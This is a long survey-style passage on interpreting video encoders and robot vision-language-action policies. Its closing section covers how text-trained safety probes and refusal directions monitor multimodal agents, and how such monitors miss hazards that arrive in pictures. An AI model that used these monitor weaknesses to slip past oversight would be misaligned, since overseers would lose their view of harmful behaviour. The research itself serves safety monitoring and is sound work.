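The score has to rise whatever the probe has learned, so even a probe trained on random labels would pass this test. Alam also found that adding the vector worked at layers 0 to 5 but had no effect at layers 6 to 11, and concluded that the physics representation is localized. But the probe reads layer 5, so adding the vector at a later layer cannot affect what it reads.

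The two papers are compatible, because Joseph and colleagues steered direction, which is circular, while Alam steered a yes-or-no property, for which one vector could be enough. Their estimates of the number of dimensions for plausibility differ, with two or three in VideoMAE-base and about 20 in V-JEPA 2. But Alam's probe was only 70.1% accurate at its best layer, so removing a few dimensions was enough to reduce it to chance. It was also 69.8% accurate at layer 0, so VideoMAE-base has no clear transition across layers, much like the smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2. To show that the vector really steers the model, an experimenter could add it at layer 5 and measure the effect with a separately trained probe at layer 11, using random vectors of the same length as a control.

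### Comparing training methods

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compared encoders that predict hidden content as vectors (V-JEPA), encoders that predict it as pixels (VideoMAE) and LTX-Video, a generator that makes videos by denoising. It used two benchmarks with strict scoring. In IntPhys2, each scene has two physically possible and two impossible clips, and counts as correct only if both possible clips score higher than both impossible ones. Random scores would achieve this 17% of the time. In MVP, the probe must judge both videos in a closely matched pair correctly, which guessing would do 25% of the time.

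The table gives the best layer's result in percent. The linear and MLP probes both use pooled vectors:

| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, MLP | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4 | 64.7 | 47.5 | 87.7 | 95.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6 | 66.0 | 47.9 | 86.3 | 94.4 |
| VideoMAE | 31.4 | 73.9 | 35.8 | 64.7 | 91.9 |
| VideoMAE-v2 | 51.0 | 58.8 | 36.0 | 66.4 | 89.9 |
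| LTX-Video | 49.7 | 48.4 | 50.2 | 68.6 | 83.0 |

An MLP probe can recover most of the information needed for MVP from the average of V-JEPA's tokens. A linear probe misses much of it, so poor linear probe performance does not show that a model lacks the information. Keeping the tokens separate instead of averaging them helps much more for VideoMAE than for V-JEPA.

The ranking depends on the probe, since the generator does worst with attentive probes but about as well as the best encoders with linear ones. Differences on IntPhys2 also mean little, because the test set has only 51 scenes and V-JEPA 2's score with attentive probes had a standard deviation of almost 12 points across training runs. The models differ in size and training data as well as in training method.

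Attentive probes trained on random labels got only 9–17% of MVP pairs right, so the high scores don't come from the probe's flexibility alone. Shuffling the frames lowered the attentive scores on MVP by 14 to 49 points, and repeating a single frame lowered them by 72 to 84. These drops may partly occur because the altered videos look unnatural. On IntPhys2, shuffling didn't change the attentive score for V-JEPA 2.1, so that score can't have depended on the correct frame order.

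Punzo and colleagues found the information easiest to read in the middle to late layers. On MVP, the MLP probe performed best on V-JEPA 2's last layer, so the late decline that Joseph and colleagues observed doesn't occur in every test. The study tested only four depths per model, so it couldn't have detected a sharp transition.

### V-JEPA 2 in eight symbols

V-JEPA 2 has no vocabulary for a logit lens to use. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) gave it a vocabulary of eight symbols, each a learned vector, and replaced each token with the nearest one. The encoder stayed frozen, and the training used no category labels. Liu tested whether clips of different actions would produce different mixtures of symbols.

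One symbol dominated all five actions. It made up nearly all the symbols in archery clips, about 90% in bowling clips and about 70% in marching clips. The symbols carried 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about which of two actions a clip showed. The paper compares this with the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry, but a fairer maximum is 1 bit, the information in a choice between two equally common actions.

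Liu interprets the shared symbol as a sign that V-JEPA 2 has learned physical structure common to all the actions, but a vocabulary of eight symbols may be too coarse to separate them. The reported differences are also statistically weak. The tests treat tokens from the same video as independent, as Liu acknowledges, and there were only nine or ten videos per action. If each video counts once, the gap between archery and bowling is about one video. The gap between archery and marching is about three, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

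### How language models follow the order of frames

A language model that processes video receives the frames as one long sequence of image tokens, each with a position code, and some of these codes are elaborately designed to convey time. *Causality Matters* (Shi, Long and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B relies on them. Reversing only the time codes lowered the probability of the right answer by less than two points, while reversing only the frames lowered it by up to 15. The larger drop shows that the model is sensitive to the order of the frames themselves, though it isn't necessarily a failure, since reversing a video can change the right answer.

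It can do so because attention runs only backwards, so a token in the last frame can compare itself with all the previous frames, whereas one in the first frame has nothing to compare itself with. To trace the route, the researchers blocked attention between groups of tokens, five layers at a time:

1. Blocking attention between frames did the most damage around layer 10.
2. Blocking attention from the question to the frames did the most damage around layer 15.
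3. Blocking attention from the final token to the frames had almost no effect, but blocking its attention to the question lowered the right answer's probability by more than 40 points in some tasks.

Information about order thus seems to build up across the frames, pass into the question tokens and reach the answer from there. When a model answers questions about spatial relations in still images, the information mostly takes the same route.

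When the question could attend to only one frame, the last frame was nearly sufficient and the first was the worst. In a fuller test, limiting the question to the last frame throughout layers 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, so the earlier frames still contribute something directly. Deleting all frame tokens from layer 20 onwards had almost no effect on accuracy. Someone monitoring what the model has understood about a sequence of events should therefore read the question tokens in late layers as well as the image tokens. The experiments used only eight frames, which Qwen merges into four, and the model may process long videos differently.

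A model can also favour one order of events without any video input. *From Vision to Language* (2026) reports that two models strongly preferred captions with "before" to captions with "after" when the video was removed. Any study that claims to find a circuit for the order of events needs this text-only baseline.

### Few dictionaries and fewer circuits

Few studies have trained dictionaries on video or traced circuits in video models. In April 2026, Dokme and Vishwanath could still describe *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* as the first systematic study of SAEs on video. Software isn't the main obstacle, since the *Prisma* toolkit from Joseph and colleagues already supports two video encoders.

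SAE features can flicker in video, a problem that doesn't arise with still images. A top-k SAE encodes each token separately and keeps only the k strongest features. If two features compete for the last place with strengths of 3.1 and 3.0, a tiny change in the next frame can swap them, so a feature for a moving hand can disappear while the hand is still there. When DINOv2 was applied frame by frame, the correlation between values in consecutive frames was 0.435 for its activations and 0.277 for SAE features. Steering a concept throughout a clip is difficult if its feature keeps switching off.

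The proposed remedy is a training term that rewards similar codes for the same place in consecutive frames. Combined with a Matryoshka SAE, it raised the correlation to 0.462, but explained variance fell from 45% to 28%. The term relies on the camera being fairly still, and it helped less on videos with more camera movement.

The dictionaries also improved action classification, from 17.4% with the raw activations to about 20%. This is weak evidence that the features are meaningful, because an SAE with random decoder directions did about as well as one with learned ones (19.6% against 19.7%). As with image SAEs, the monosemanticity score depended on which model measured similarity. In Dokme and Vishwanath's tests, VideoMAE's features scored 0.97 and DINOv2's about 0.37 when similarity was measured with the encoder that produced them, but both scored 0.68 when it was measured with CLIP.

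Tjitrahardja trained a dictionary of 16,384 features on V-JEPA 2 and looked for those most active around the moment when an object starts to change. Reviewing five clips per feature yielded tentative descriptions for five of the top ten. The clearest one fires when a hand moves an object or shifts its grip on it. No feature reliably marks the moment when the change starts. The strongest correlation between the time of a feature's peak and the annotated time was 0.15, not far above what chance would produce among so many features. The annotated moments also tend to fall near the middle of the clip, so some features may simply respond to mid-clip frames. Comparing the same period in clips without a change would help rule these out.

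Work on circuits is at an earlier stage. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) applies activation patching to contrasting pairs of videos in a 12-layer video transformer, to separate the roles of attention and MLPs in representing the outcome of an action. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) studies how components of video transformers work together. The IntPhys pairs would suit a full circuit search, because the two videos in each pair are identical until the frame where one becomes impossible.

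## Interpreting robot policies that see, read and act

A VLA processes image and text tokens much as a VLM does. To interpret one, researchers must also analyse the part that generates movements and run the robot to test whether an explanation holds.

### From image tokens to movements

OpenVLA's language model produces movements itself, without a separate component for them. At each step, it writes seven tokens, one for each dimension of the movement (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper). OpenVLA-OFT, a later version, outputs continuous numbers instead and predicts eight movements at once.

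Many newer VLAs attach a second transformer, called an action expert, to a VLM. In π0.5, the successor to π0, the expert has 18 layers, and its tokens can attend to the VLM's tokens in every layer. NVIDIA's GR00T models feed the VLM's output into a diffusion transformer through cross-attention. In SmolVLA, a small policy, the expert's layers alternate between attending to the VLM and to the action tokens.

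These experts generate movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Training mixes a demonstrated movement with random noise, and the expert learns to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the movement:

```
x_t = (1 − t)·noise + t·movement
target velocity = movement − noise
```

If the noise is 0.8 and the movement is 0.2, the velocity is −0.6, and ten steps of −0.06 lead from the noise to the movement. π0.5 generates 50 future movements together this way, each with its own action token.

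The policy then carries out some of these movements, takes in a new camera image and plans the next ones. This closed loop is a stricter test than a single prediction because an error changes the next image. If the gripper drifts by a centimetre, the new image may differ slightly from the training data, and the policy may drift further. As a rough illustration, a policy with a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step would complete only about 5% of 300-step tasks. Real policies can recover from some errors, so the true figure varies between them. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that researchers should also judge each input's contribution by its effects on later states and actions.

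### Injecting one task into another

The largest study of VLAs so far, first posted in March 2026, covers more than 420,000 simulated and real runs. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, tested five VLAs, mostly on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks on which these policies usually succeed. Their main experiment extends activation patching from one forward pass to a whole run:

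1. Record the policy's activations while it successfully does task A in scene A.
2. Put the policy in scene B with the instruction for task B.
3. At every step, overwrite its activations at chosen layers with those recorded at the same step of task A.
4. Check whether each movement points more in the direction of the movement recorded for A or of the normal movement for B.

For π0.5, they overwrote all 50 action tokens at layers 16 and 17 of the expert. The main figures leave out steps where the two similarities differ by no more than 0.05:

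| Policy | Runs | Follows the injected task | Completes the task in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

Only π0.5's figure is robust to the choice of measure. Including the near-ties lowers OpenVLA-OFT to 77.9% and X-VLA to 39.5%. When Grant and colleagues compared the gripper's velocity instead, GR00T's figure fell to 6.7%. SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments, with 78.6% for injection into the expert and 25.6% for injection into the VLM.

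These rates should also be compared with a random baseline rather than with zero. When the researchers injected random vectors of the same length into π0.5, 45.5% of 200 runs counted as following the injected task, because a meaningless movement is about equally likely to resemble either task. The study also includes ACT, a policy without language, but injection didn't change its output, so it provides no evidence either way.

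### Stored coordinates or a concept of the task

With the injected activations, the arm in scene B moved to where the objects had been in scene A. If the activations meant "pick up the soup", the arm should have moved to the soup's location in scene B. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores a movement tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

They argue that steering a single feature could not have shown this. If the soup was on the left in every demonstration, a feature for soup and a feature for "left" would fire on the same frames, and strengthening either would send the arm left. But moving the soup to the right and then steering the feature would distinguish the two explanations.

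For a test on a real arm, the researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks. They then injected activations recorded during block stacking while the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl. The arm went to the blocks in all 26 runs. When they swapped the two tasks, it completed the injected task in 18 of 26 runs, and the other runs went wrong after it failed to grasp the toy. Random vectors produced the injected task in one of 48 runs. The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position during recording. In all 50 runs, the gripper closed at the old position, on air or on whatever block was there.

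This result is weaker evidence about what π0.5 has learned than it seems. Layers 16 and 17 are the last two of the expert's 18 layers, and their output is converted to a velocity with almost no further processing. Overwriting them at every action token therefore fixes the velocity, whatever the camera shows. In the paper's appendix, the output matches the recorded movement exactly when the run also starts from the recorded noise. Even a policy that had worked out its movements from a perfect concept of the task would repeat them if its last layers were overwritten this way, and would miss an object that had moved since the recording.

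Without injection, the same policy reached for the displaced object, so in ordinary use it takes some account of where things are. Other results suggest that π0.5 depends heavily on familiar positions. In an earlier benchmark that moved the objects in LIBERO scenes, its success rate fell from 92–98% to 8–38%. However, the drop could also occur if the policy looks for the object but locates it poorly in unfamiliar layouts. Injecting at an early layer of the expert, with the object moved, would be a better test because the later layers could still attend to the new scene and correct the movement.

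### How much the instruction matters

Grant and colleagues also ran the policies with an empty instruction. In LIBERO's goal suite, ten tasks share one scene, so the picture doesn't reveal which one to do. In the object suite, the scene gives more of a clue:

| Policy | Object suite, correct → empty | Goal suite, correct → empty |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% → 31.6% | 92.6% → 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0% → 96.0% | 98.0% → 12.0% |
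| X-VLA | 100.0% → 60.0% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% → 70.0% | 97.0% → 0.0% |

SmolVLA is the exception, since it never completed an object task without the instruction. π0.5 did a task in 29 of 30 runs when told not to. Yet linear probes distinguished the kinds of instruction with more than 99% accuracy in every VLA. As with the image tokens of VLMs, information that a probe can detect may have little effect on the output.

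The clearest causal evidence about goals comes from editing the VLM. The researchers replaced the instruction with filler words and added a single direction at those positions in layer 2 of π0.5's VLM. The policy then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random direction. Similar edits worked on all the other VLAs except OpenVLA-OFT. The added direction came from runs in the same scene, so the test doesn't show whether it represents an object or a place. Moving the objects would help distinguish these too.

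In October 2026, Wulff and Cangelosi's *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* used patching to study which changes of wording matter inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The paper tested five kinds of change: a synonym, a more general word ("fruit" for "apple"), a reversed direction ("right" for "left"), an object that isn't in the scene, and an empty instruction. It measured how patching each layer of the expert changed the flow-matching error at 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations.

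Reversed directions had the largest estimated effects in the early layers of both models, and empty instructions also had strong effects. Naming an absent object made little difference. In GR00T, it had about the same effect as a synonym, which fits Grant and colleagues' finding that policies often rely on the scene. GR00T's expert receives text only in every fourth layer, and language had most of its effect in the first third of the network. In π0.5, the effects were spread over early and later layers.

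The map of π0.5's layers is less reliable because it rests mainly on attribution patching, which estimates the effects of patching from gradients. When Wulff and Cangelosi checked these estimates against real patching, the correlation was 0.95 for GR00T but 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions, π0.5's estimates had the wrong sign. Gradient estimates also failed in image encoders, so they need checking on every new model.

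The error measures distance from the original demonstration, so a large effect doesn't show that the model understood the word. A policy that correctly goes right when told "right" scores as badly as one that is confused. The study used no live runs. Letting the robot act on the reversed instruction would show whether it followed the instruction or was confused by it.

### Good reconstructions and failed runs

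Closed-loop runs also provide a hard test for SAEs. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 of them and let the robots run with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations. One version encoded each action token separately. The other averaged the tokens first and then wrote the same reconstruction back to every position. The success rates are averages over layers and tasks:

| Policy | No SAE | Separate tokens | Averaged tokens |
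|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Averaging across the action tokens ruined π0.5's behaviour, although the SAE's R² stayed above 0.95. The 50 tokens describe successive movements, which can belong to different phases of the task. If the first 25 keep the gripper open (0) and the last 25 close it (1), their average is 0.5, and writing that value back to every token would keep the gripper half closed throughout. The R² probably measures how well the SAE reconstructs the average, since that was its training target, so it doesn't measure what was lost in averaging.

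Even without averaging, reconstruction error was a poor predictor of how much a policy's success rate fell. X-VLA's separate-token SAEs left only 0.8% of the variance unexplained, yet its success rate fell by almost half, while OpenVLA-OFT's left 7.2% unexplained and its success rate fell much less. At one layer of π0.5, raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 per token increased success on spatial tasks from 8 to 28 runs out of 30.

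Training the SAE to give similar codes to consecutive time steps, much like the remedy for flickering video features, lowered success in all five policies compared with ordinary separate-token SAEs. The codes of neighbouring steps became almost identical, which probably erased the differences between phases. The researchers tested only one strength for this training term, so a weaker one might do less harm.

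Inserting an SAE into the original OpenVLA reduced success to zero at every layer except the last, although R² was 0.87–0.96. Grant and colleagues attribute this to the discretised movements. OpenVLA picks the highest-scoring of 256 values for each dimension of a movement, so a small error can change the choice, and each later token depends on the ones before it. A shift to the neighbouring value changes a movement by only 0.4% of its range, so the failures must come from larger jumps or from many small errors adding up. Inserting SAEs does much less damage in OpenVLA-OFT, which supports the explanation, but that model also differs from OpenVLA in other ways, such as predicting several movements at once.

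One safeguard is to add only the intended change to the original activation. In one test on each of three policies, writing the averaged SAE's output back this way removed most or all of the collapse. But this method also makes the test easier to pass, because whatever the dictionary missed stays in the activation.

Another is to train the dictionary to avoid the errors that matter. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) weights each reconstruction error e by its estimated effect on the movement:

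```
cost = average of (e·g)²
```

The vector g is the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's movement. Training does not penalize an error at right angles to every g, because such an error should hardly change what the robot does. On the VLA MolmoAct2, dictionaries trained this way had a lower R² but preserved the probabilities of recorded movements better.

### Features with tested names

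Swann and colleagues (2026) found that most SAE features in π0.5 and OpenVLA fire only on a few episodes or scenes, and that at most one in ten is general. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) argue that this is because those SAEs averaged all the tokens of a frame. They instead encoded each token separately and chose feature names from a fixed list, such as "gripper about to close". They counted a name as confirmed only if it still fitted on runs not used to choose it, and found many general features this way.

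They also tested the feature names by fixing a single feature at a high value while OpenVLA ran. For 12 of 14 motion concepts, the share of steps in which the arm moved as the name predicted rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. So discretised movements don't rule out steering OpenVLA with single features, even though replacing a whole activation with its reconstruction fails.

On π0.5, the features detect failures only slightly better than the raw activations (0.991 against 0.988, where 0.5 is chance), but with half as many false alarms. Their main advantage is that they can suggest a cause. When the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misestimated the bowl's position or triggered the grip too early. If the "about to close" feature is active and the "gripper near bowl" feature is not, the second explanation is more likely.

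### Steering speed, height and success

The first attempts at steering VLAs didn't need an SAE. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the logit lens to weights instead of activations. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which words it promotes. The researchers chose neurons that promote words such as "slow" or "up" and held their activations at a fixed value.

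In simulation, "fast" neurons made OpenVLA's gripper move 28% further on average than "slow" neurons did. On a real arm, the researchers steered π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. The "low" neurons produced the lowest paths and the "slow" neurons the smallest movements, while "high" and "fast" had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already represent its normal movement as high and fast. Steering random neurons also had little effect, and adding the words to the instruction worked less well than steering. In the speed tests, however, the arm carried out only the unsteered movements while the computer recorded what the steered model would have done, so the "slow" result on the real arm is not closed-loop.

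Later work tries to make policies succeed more often. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, collected up to ten successful and ten failed runs per task and trained linear classifiers to recognise failure from π0.5's action tokens. In each layer, they steered the token whose classifier worked best, using the classifier's weights v as the direction:

```
r̃ = r + s·α·(‖r‖ / ‖v‖)·v        (s = +1 or −1)
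```

On 15 LIBERO tasks with changed backgrounds or object positions, average success rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. It rose from 18% to 38% on two tasks with a real arm, and from 35.4% to 55.4% on eight tasks with Cosmos Policy, which builds on a video generator. π0.5 already completed the 15 LIBERO tasks about 10–85% of the time, so the gain may not apply to tasks it always fails.

The random-direction control scored 44.0%, so the direction matters. But a direction computed by subtracting the average activation of failed runs from that of successful runs, at the same positions, reached 62.6% without using the classifier's weights. Generating 16 candidate movements and choosing the best reached 58.6% and took eight times as long.

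It is unclear what the direction v represents. It points towards activations that the classifier associates with failure, so steering away from it (s = −1) should help. But Lei and colleagues chose the sign by trial, and in six of the 15 tasks and both real-arm tasks they steered towards "failure". Three of the four largest gains came from these tasks. Lei and colleagues suggest that v may represent some property of the task that a policy can have too much or too little of. The direction is useful for control, but the classifier hasn't identified what makes a run fail.

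The directions don't always work in other variations of a task either. A vector for putting a bowl on a plate against a new background raised success from 62% to 86% when the objects had changed places. Another, for putting soup in a basket, came from a variation in which the robot confused the soup with butter. It lowered success in a variation in which the robot confused the soup with salad dressing. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) also steers with activations from successful and failed runs, but according to Lei and colleagues it was aimed at partly trained policies on their original tasks.

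Researchers can also control the target object more finely. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* compares ordinary SAE features with blocks of three directions that switch on together, which suit properties such as position that vary along curves. With two objects at opposite ends of a table, the researchers looked for the fewest features that would redirect MolmoAct2's reach from one to the other, then tested them on new episodes. At the noun in the instruction, about two blocks reproduced 84% of the effect of patching the whole activation, while three or four SAE features reproduced 82%. Two blocks contain six directions, so the SAE method changed fewer numbers. In the image tokens, SAE features reproduced 97% of the effect, compared with 85% for blocks.

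Interpretability can also guide retraining. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads whose activations are similar when the robot needs to make similar movements. They fine-tuned only the 20 heads that best fit this pattern and the MLPs in the same layers, using 20 demonstrations per task. In nine of ten comparisons on a real arm, this matched or beat a standard method that trains over 20 times as many parameters. With π0, for example, it succeeded at putting a cube in a bowl 85% of the time, against 60% for the standard method. The selected heads can't account for the improvement alone, because training them without the MLPs reached only 10% success on a task where training both reached 80%.

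## Using text-derived safety signals to oversee agents that see

Suppose a company monitors an AI agent with a linear probe trained on text to detect harmful requests. Such probes work fairly well on text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), probes for detecting conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on new datasets. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Probes need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes systems in which probes select conversations for a more compute-intensive monitor to review.

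The company then has the agent work from screenshots or camera images, so a hazard can reach the model in an image. VLMs often miss such hazards. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, report a pilot test in which 98.3% of responses were safe when the text expressed the danger, but only 53.3% when the picture did. If the probe relies on the same internal signals as the model's refusals, it will miss many of the cases where the company needs it most.

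### Layers that respond to harmful text

Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, looked for these signals in Llama 3.2 11B Vision. At each layer, they compared the last token's activations for pairs of inputs. In some pairs both inputs were harmless, and in others one was harmful:

```
gap = average cos(harmless, harmless) − average cos(harmless, harmful)
```

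For text, the gap appeared around layer 9 and peaked near layer 20, but these layers showed no clear gap when the harm was in the picture.

They then trained a set of vectors to insert between the picture and the question, so that the model would refuse harmful pictures and otherwise answer as before. Refusals rose from 25% to 82% for harmful inputs, but only from 0.25% to 0.5% for harmless ones. The inserted vectors changed the activations more for harmful pictures than for harmless ones, and this difference grew over the same layers, 9 to 20. The model must have had information that distinguished the pictures, although the cosine gap didn't show it. The training used 400 harmful examples with pictures, so the result doesn't show that text data alone would have been enough.

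### Refusal neurons in ten models

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) compared text and pictures in ten VLMs with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers used activation patching to find individual neurons that contribute to refusal, and kept only those whose effect clearly exceeded that of control neurons. In the picture search, they always asked the same neutral question, which was how to perform the activity shown, step by step, so only the picture could give the model a reason to refuse.

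They found 48 to 130 neurons per model that affected refusal for text, about 88 on average, and 0 to 9 for pictures. The text neurons also affected refusal on a different set of requests in all ten models, but the effects of the picture neurons mostly disappeared on new pictures. Two models had no picture neurons. One had refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures, so there was little refusal to explain, but the other, Gemma 4 31B, had refused more than 90%.

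Refusals of harmful pictures also seem to depend partly on the text neurons. When the input was a harmful picture with the neutral question, patching the text neurons lowered the refusal rate by 20 percentage points on average, while patching the picture neurons had no consistent effect. This fits the earlier finding that circuits for text and pictures overlap most at the answer position, since Li, Zhang and colleagues measured neurons at the last token. An overseer could therefore try reading the text neurons on pictures too, though they may not activate when the model fails to detect a hazard.

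The paper also reports that about 5 directions capture the refusal signal for text, while pictures need at least 50. This claim is less secure than the neuron counts. The table shows how much refusal changed, in percentage points, when the researchers removed directions from one layer of Qwen2.5-VL:

| Directions | Text | Text, random directions | Pictures | Pictures, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
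| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

The effect for text levels off at five directions and is never more than a few points. After subtracting the effect of removing random directions, the effect for pictures is 25 points with one direction and 28 with fifty, so most of the apparent growth comes from removing more directions of any kind. Without that subtraction, the change for pictures grew by 9 to 35 points between 5 and 50 directions across the four models with a measurable effect.

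Random changes disturb refusal of pictures much more than refusal of text. This may also have made picture neurons harder to find, because each had to stand out from controls that probably varied more. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe the picture signal as diffuse rather than absent. A probe can add up a weak signal across thousands of neurons, so being diffuse doesn't by itself prevent the signal from being monitored.

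The same study measured refusal of 472 harmful requests in several forms. The table gives percentages for five of the models, with the neutral question in the last two columns:

| Model | Typed request | Harmful text inside a picture | Harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 95.1 | 89.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 89.2 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
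| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 61.7 | 10.4 |

Models usually refuse harmful requests written inside a picture because they can read the text, an ability that typographic attacks also exploit. The drop in refusals for natural pictures is harder to interpret, because a picture of a weapon with a general question may not convey the same request as a typed sentence. Some of the missing refusals may therefore be reasonable.

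### Adding a signal and reading one

Other results seem to contradict the claim that text safety signals don't work on pictures. In June 2026, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed a refusal direction d from text alone, as the difference between average activations on refused and answered prompts. They then asked VLMs to caption pictures and strengthened whatever part of each activation lay along d:

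```
h̃ = h + α·(h·d)·d
```

At most layers, this made the models refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones. But at layer 10 of Gemma 3, it made the model refuse 96.4% of the harmless pictures.

The conflict mostly disappears once we distinguish adding a signal from reading it. A steering vector works if later layers respond to it, whatever the picture shows, but a monitor needs a signal that the picture produced. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* about their refusal direction, which changed what models did but may not be what they normally rely on.

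The high refusal rate for harmless pictures also has a simple explanation. D'Incà and colleagues found that pictures of both kinds lay far along the refusal direction in Gemma 3. With α = 1, the formula doubles an activation's coordinate on d. The numbers in this example are invented, with a text monitor that raises an alarm above 0:

| Input | Coordinate on d | Alarm? | After steering | After subtracting 5.5 |
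|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless text | −2 | no | −4 | |
| Harmful text | 2 | yes | 4 | |
| Harmless picture | 5 | yes | 10 | −0.5 |
| Harmful picture | 6 | yes | 12 | 0.5 |

The monitor flags every picture, and steering pushes the model towards refusal for every picture. The paper's remedy is to subtract μ, the average activation for plain pictures in random colours, which show nothing harmful or harmless. In the example, that average is 5.5, and subtracting it makes a threshold of 0 work again.

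D'Incà and colleagues conclude that re-centring recovers a separation between safe and unsafe pictures that the raw activations lacked. For a linear probe w, however, the subtraction can't change how the pictures rank:

```
w·(h − μ) = w·h − w·μ
```

The last term is the same for every picture. The separation grew in the paper because the paper used cosine similarity, which divides by the length of the activation, and removing a large shared component shortens the activation. The raw coordinate already contained the information but needed a different threshold. The same problem could explain why Li, Yao and colleagues found no gap for pictures. If all image inputs share a large component, the cosine between any two of them is high, and a real difference barely changes it.

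With re-centring and an automatic choice of layer and strength, the direction from text worked on all five models. The table gives the share of pictures refused, in percent:

| Model | Harmless pictures | Harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 |
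| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 |

This version steers only when the re-centred coordinate is positive, so it includes a detector. The task was always captioning, so the wording didn't indicate which pictures were harmful. A refusal direction from text can therefore help detect harmful pictures, at least when the picture is harmful in itself. However, the method reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions with pictures, from 50.8% to 38.2%.

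Hazards that arise only from a picture and a request together are harder. Xiao and colleagues derived a direction by comparing harmful text that the model refused with risky combinations that it answered. Adding the direction generally raised refusal on both risky combinations and harmless inputs, but at a few layers the effect was much larger on the risky combinations. They refined the direction from one of these layers, and unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B on the SIUO benchmark fell from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70%, so the model wasn't simply refusing more. The refinement used 300 examples from VLSBench, another safety benchmark, and all 217 examples from MM-Vet, a test of general ability, so the good results on those two are weaker evidence.

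### What a probe on pictures has learned

An overseer could instead train a probe on pictures, but the usual benchmarks make such a probe easy to misjudge. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined five public benchmarks in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. In three of them, a simple classifier could separate safe from unsafe examples by pixel statistics such as colour, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 1.00. They also paired harmless and harmful prompts with the same photographs. A probe given a grey canvas instead of the photograph still scored 0.96 from the wording alone.

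They therefore built groups of four inputs by pairing two scenes with two requests. One scene is safe and the other hazardous, for example fresh and spoiled food. One request asks for a description and the other for help with an action, such as serving the food. Only the hazardous scene with the action request is unsafe. A probe that uses only the scene or only the request can't distinguish this case from one of the safe ones, so it can rank the unsafe case first in at most half of the groups. Linear probes ranked it first in 95.8% of groups for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2, a smaller VLM.

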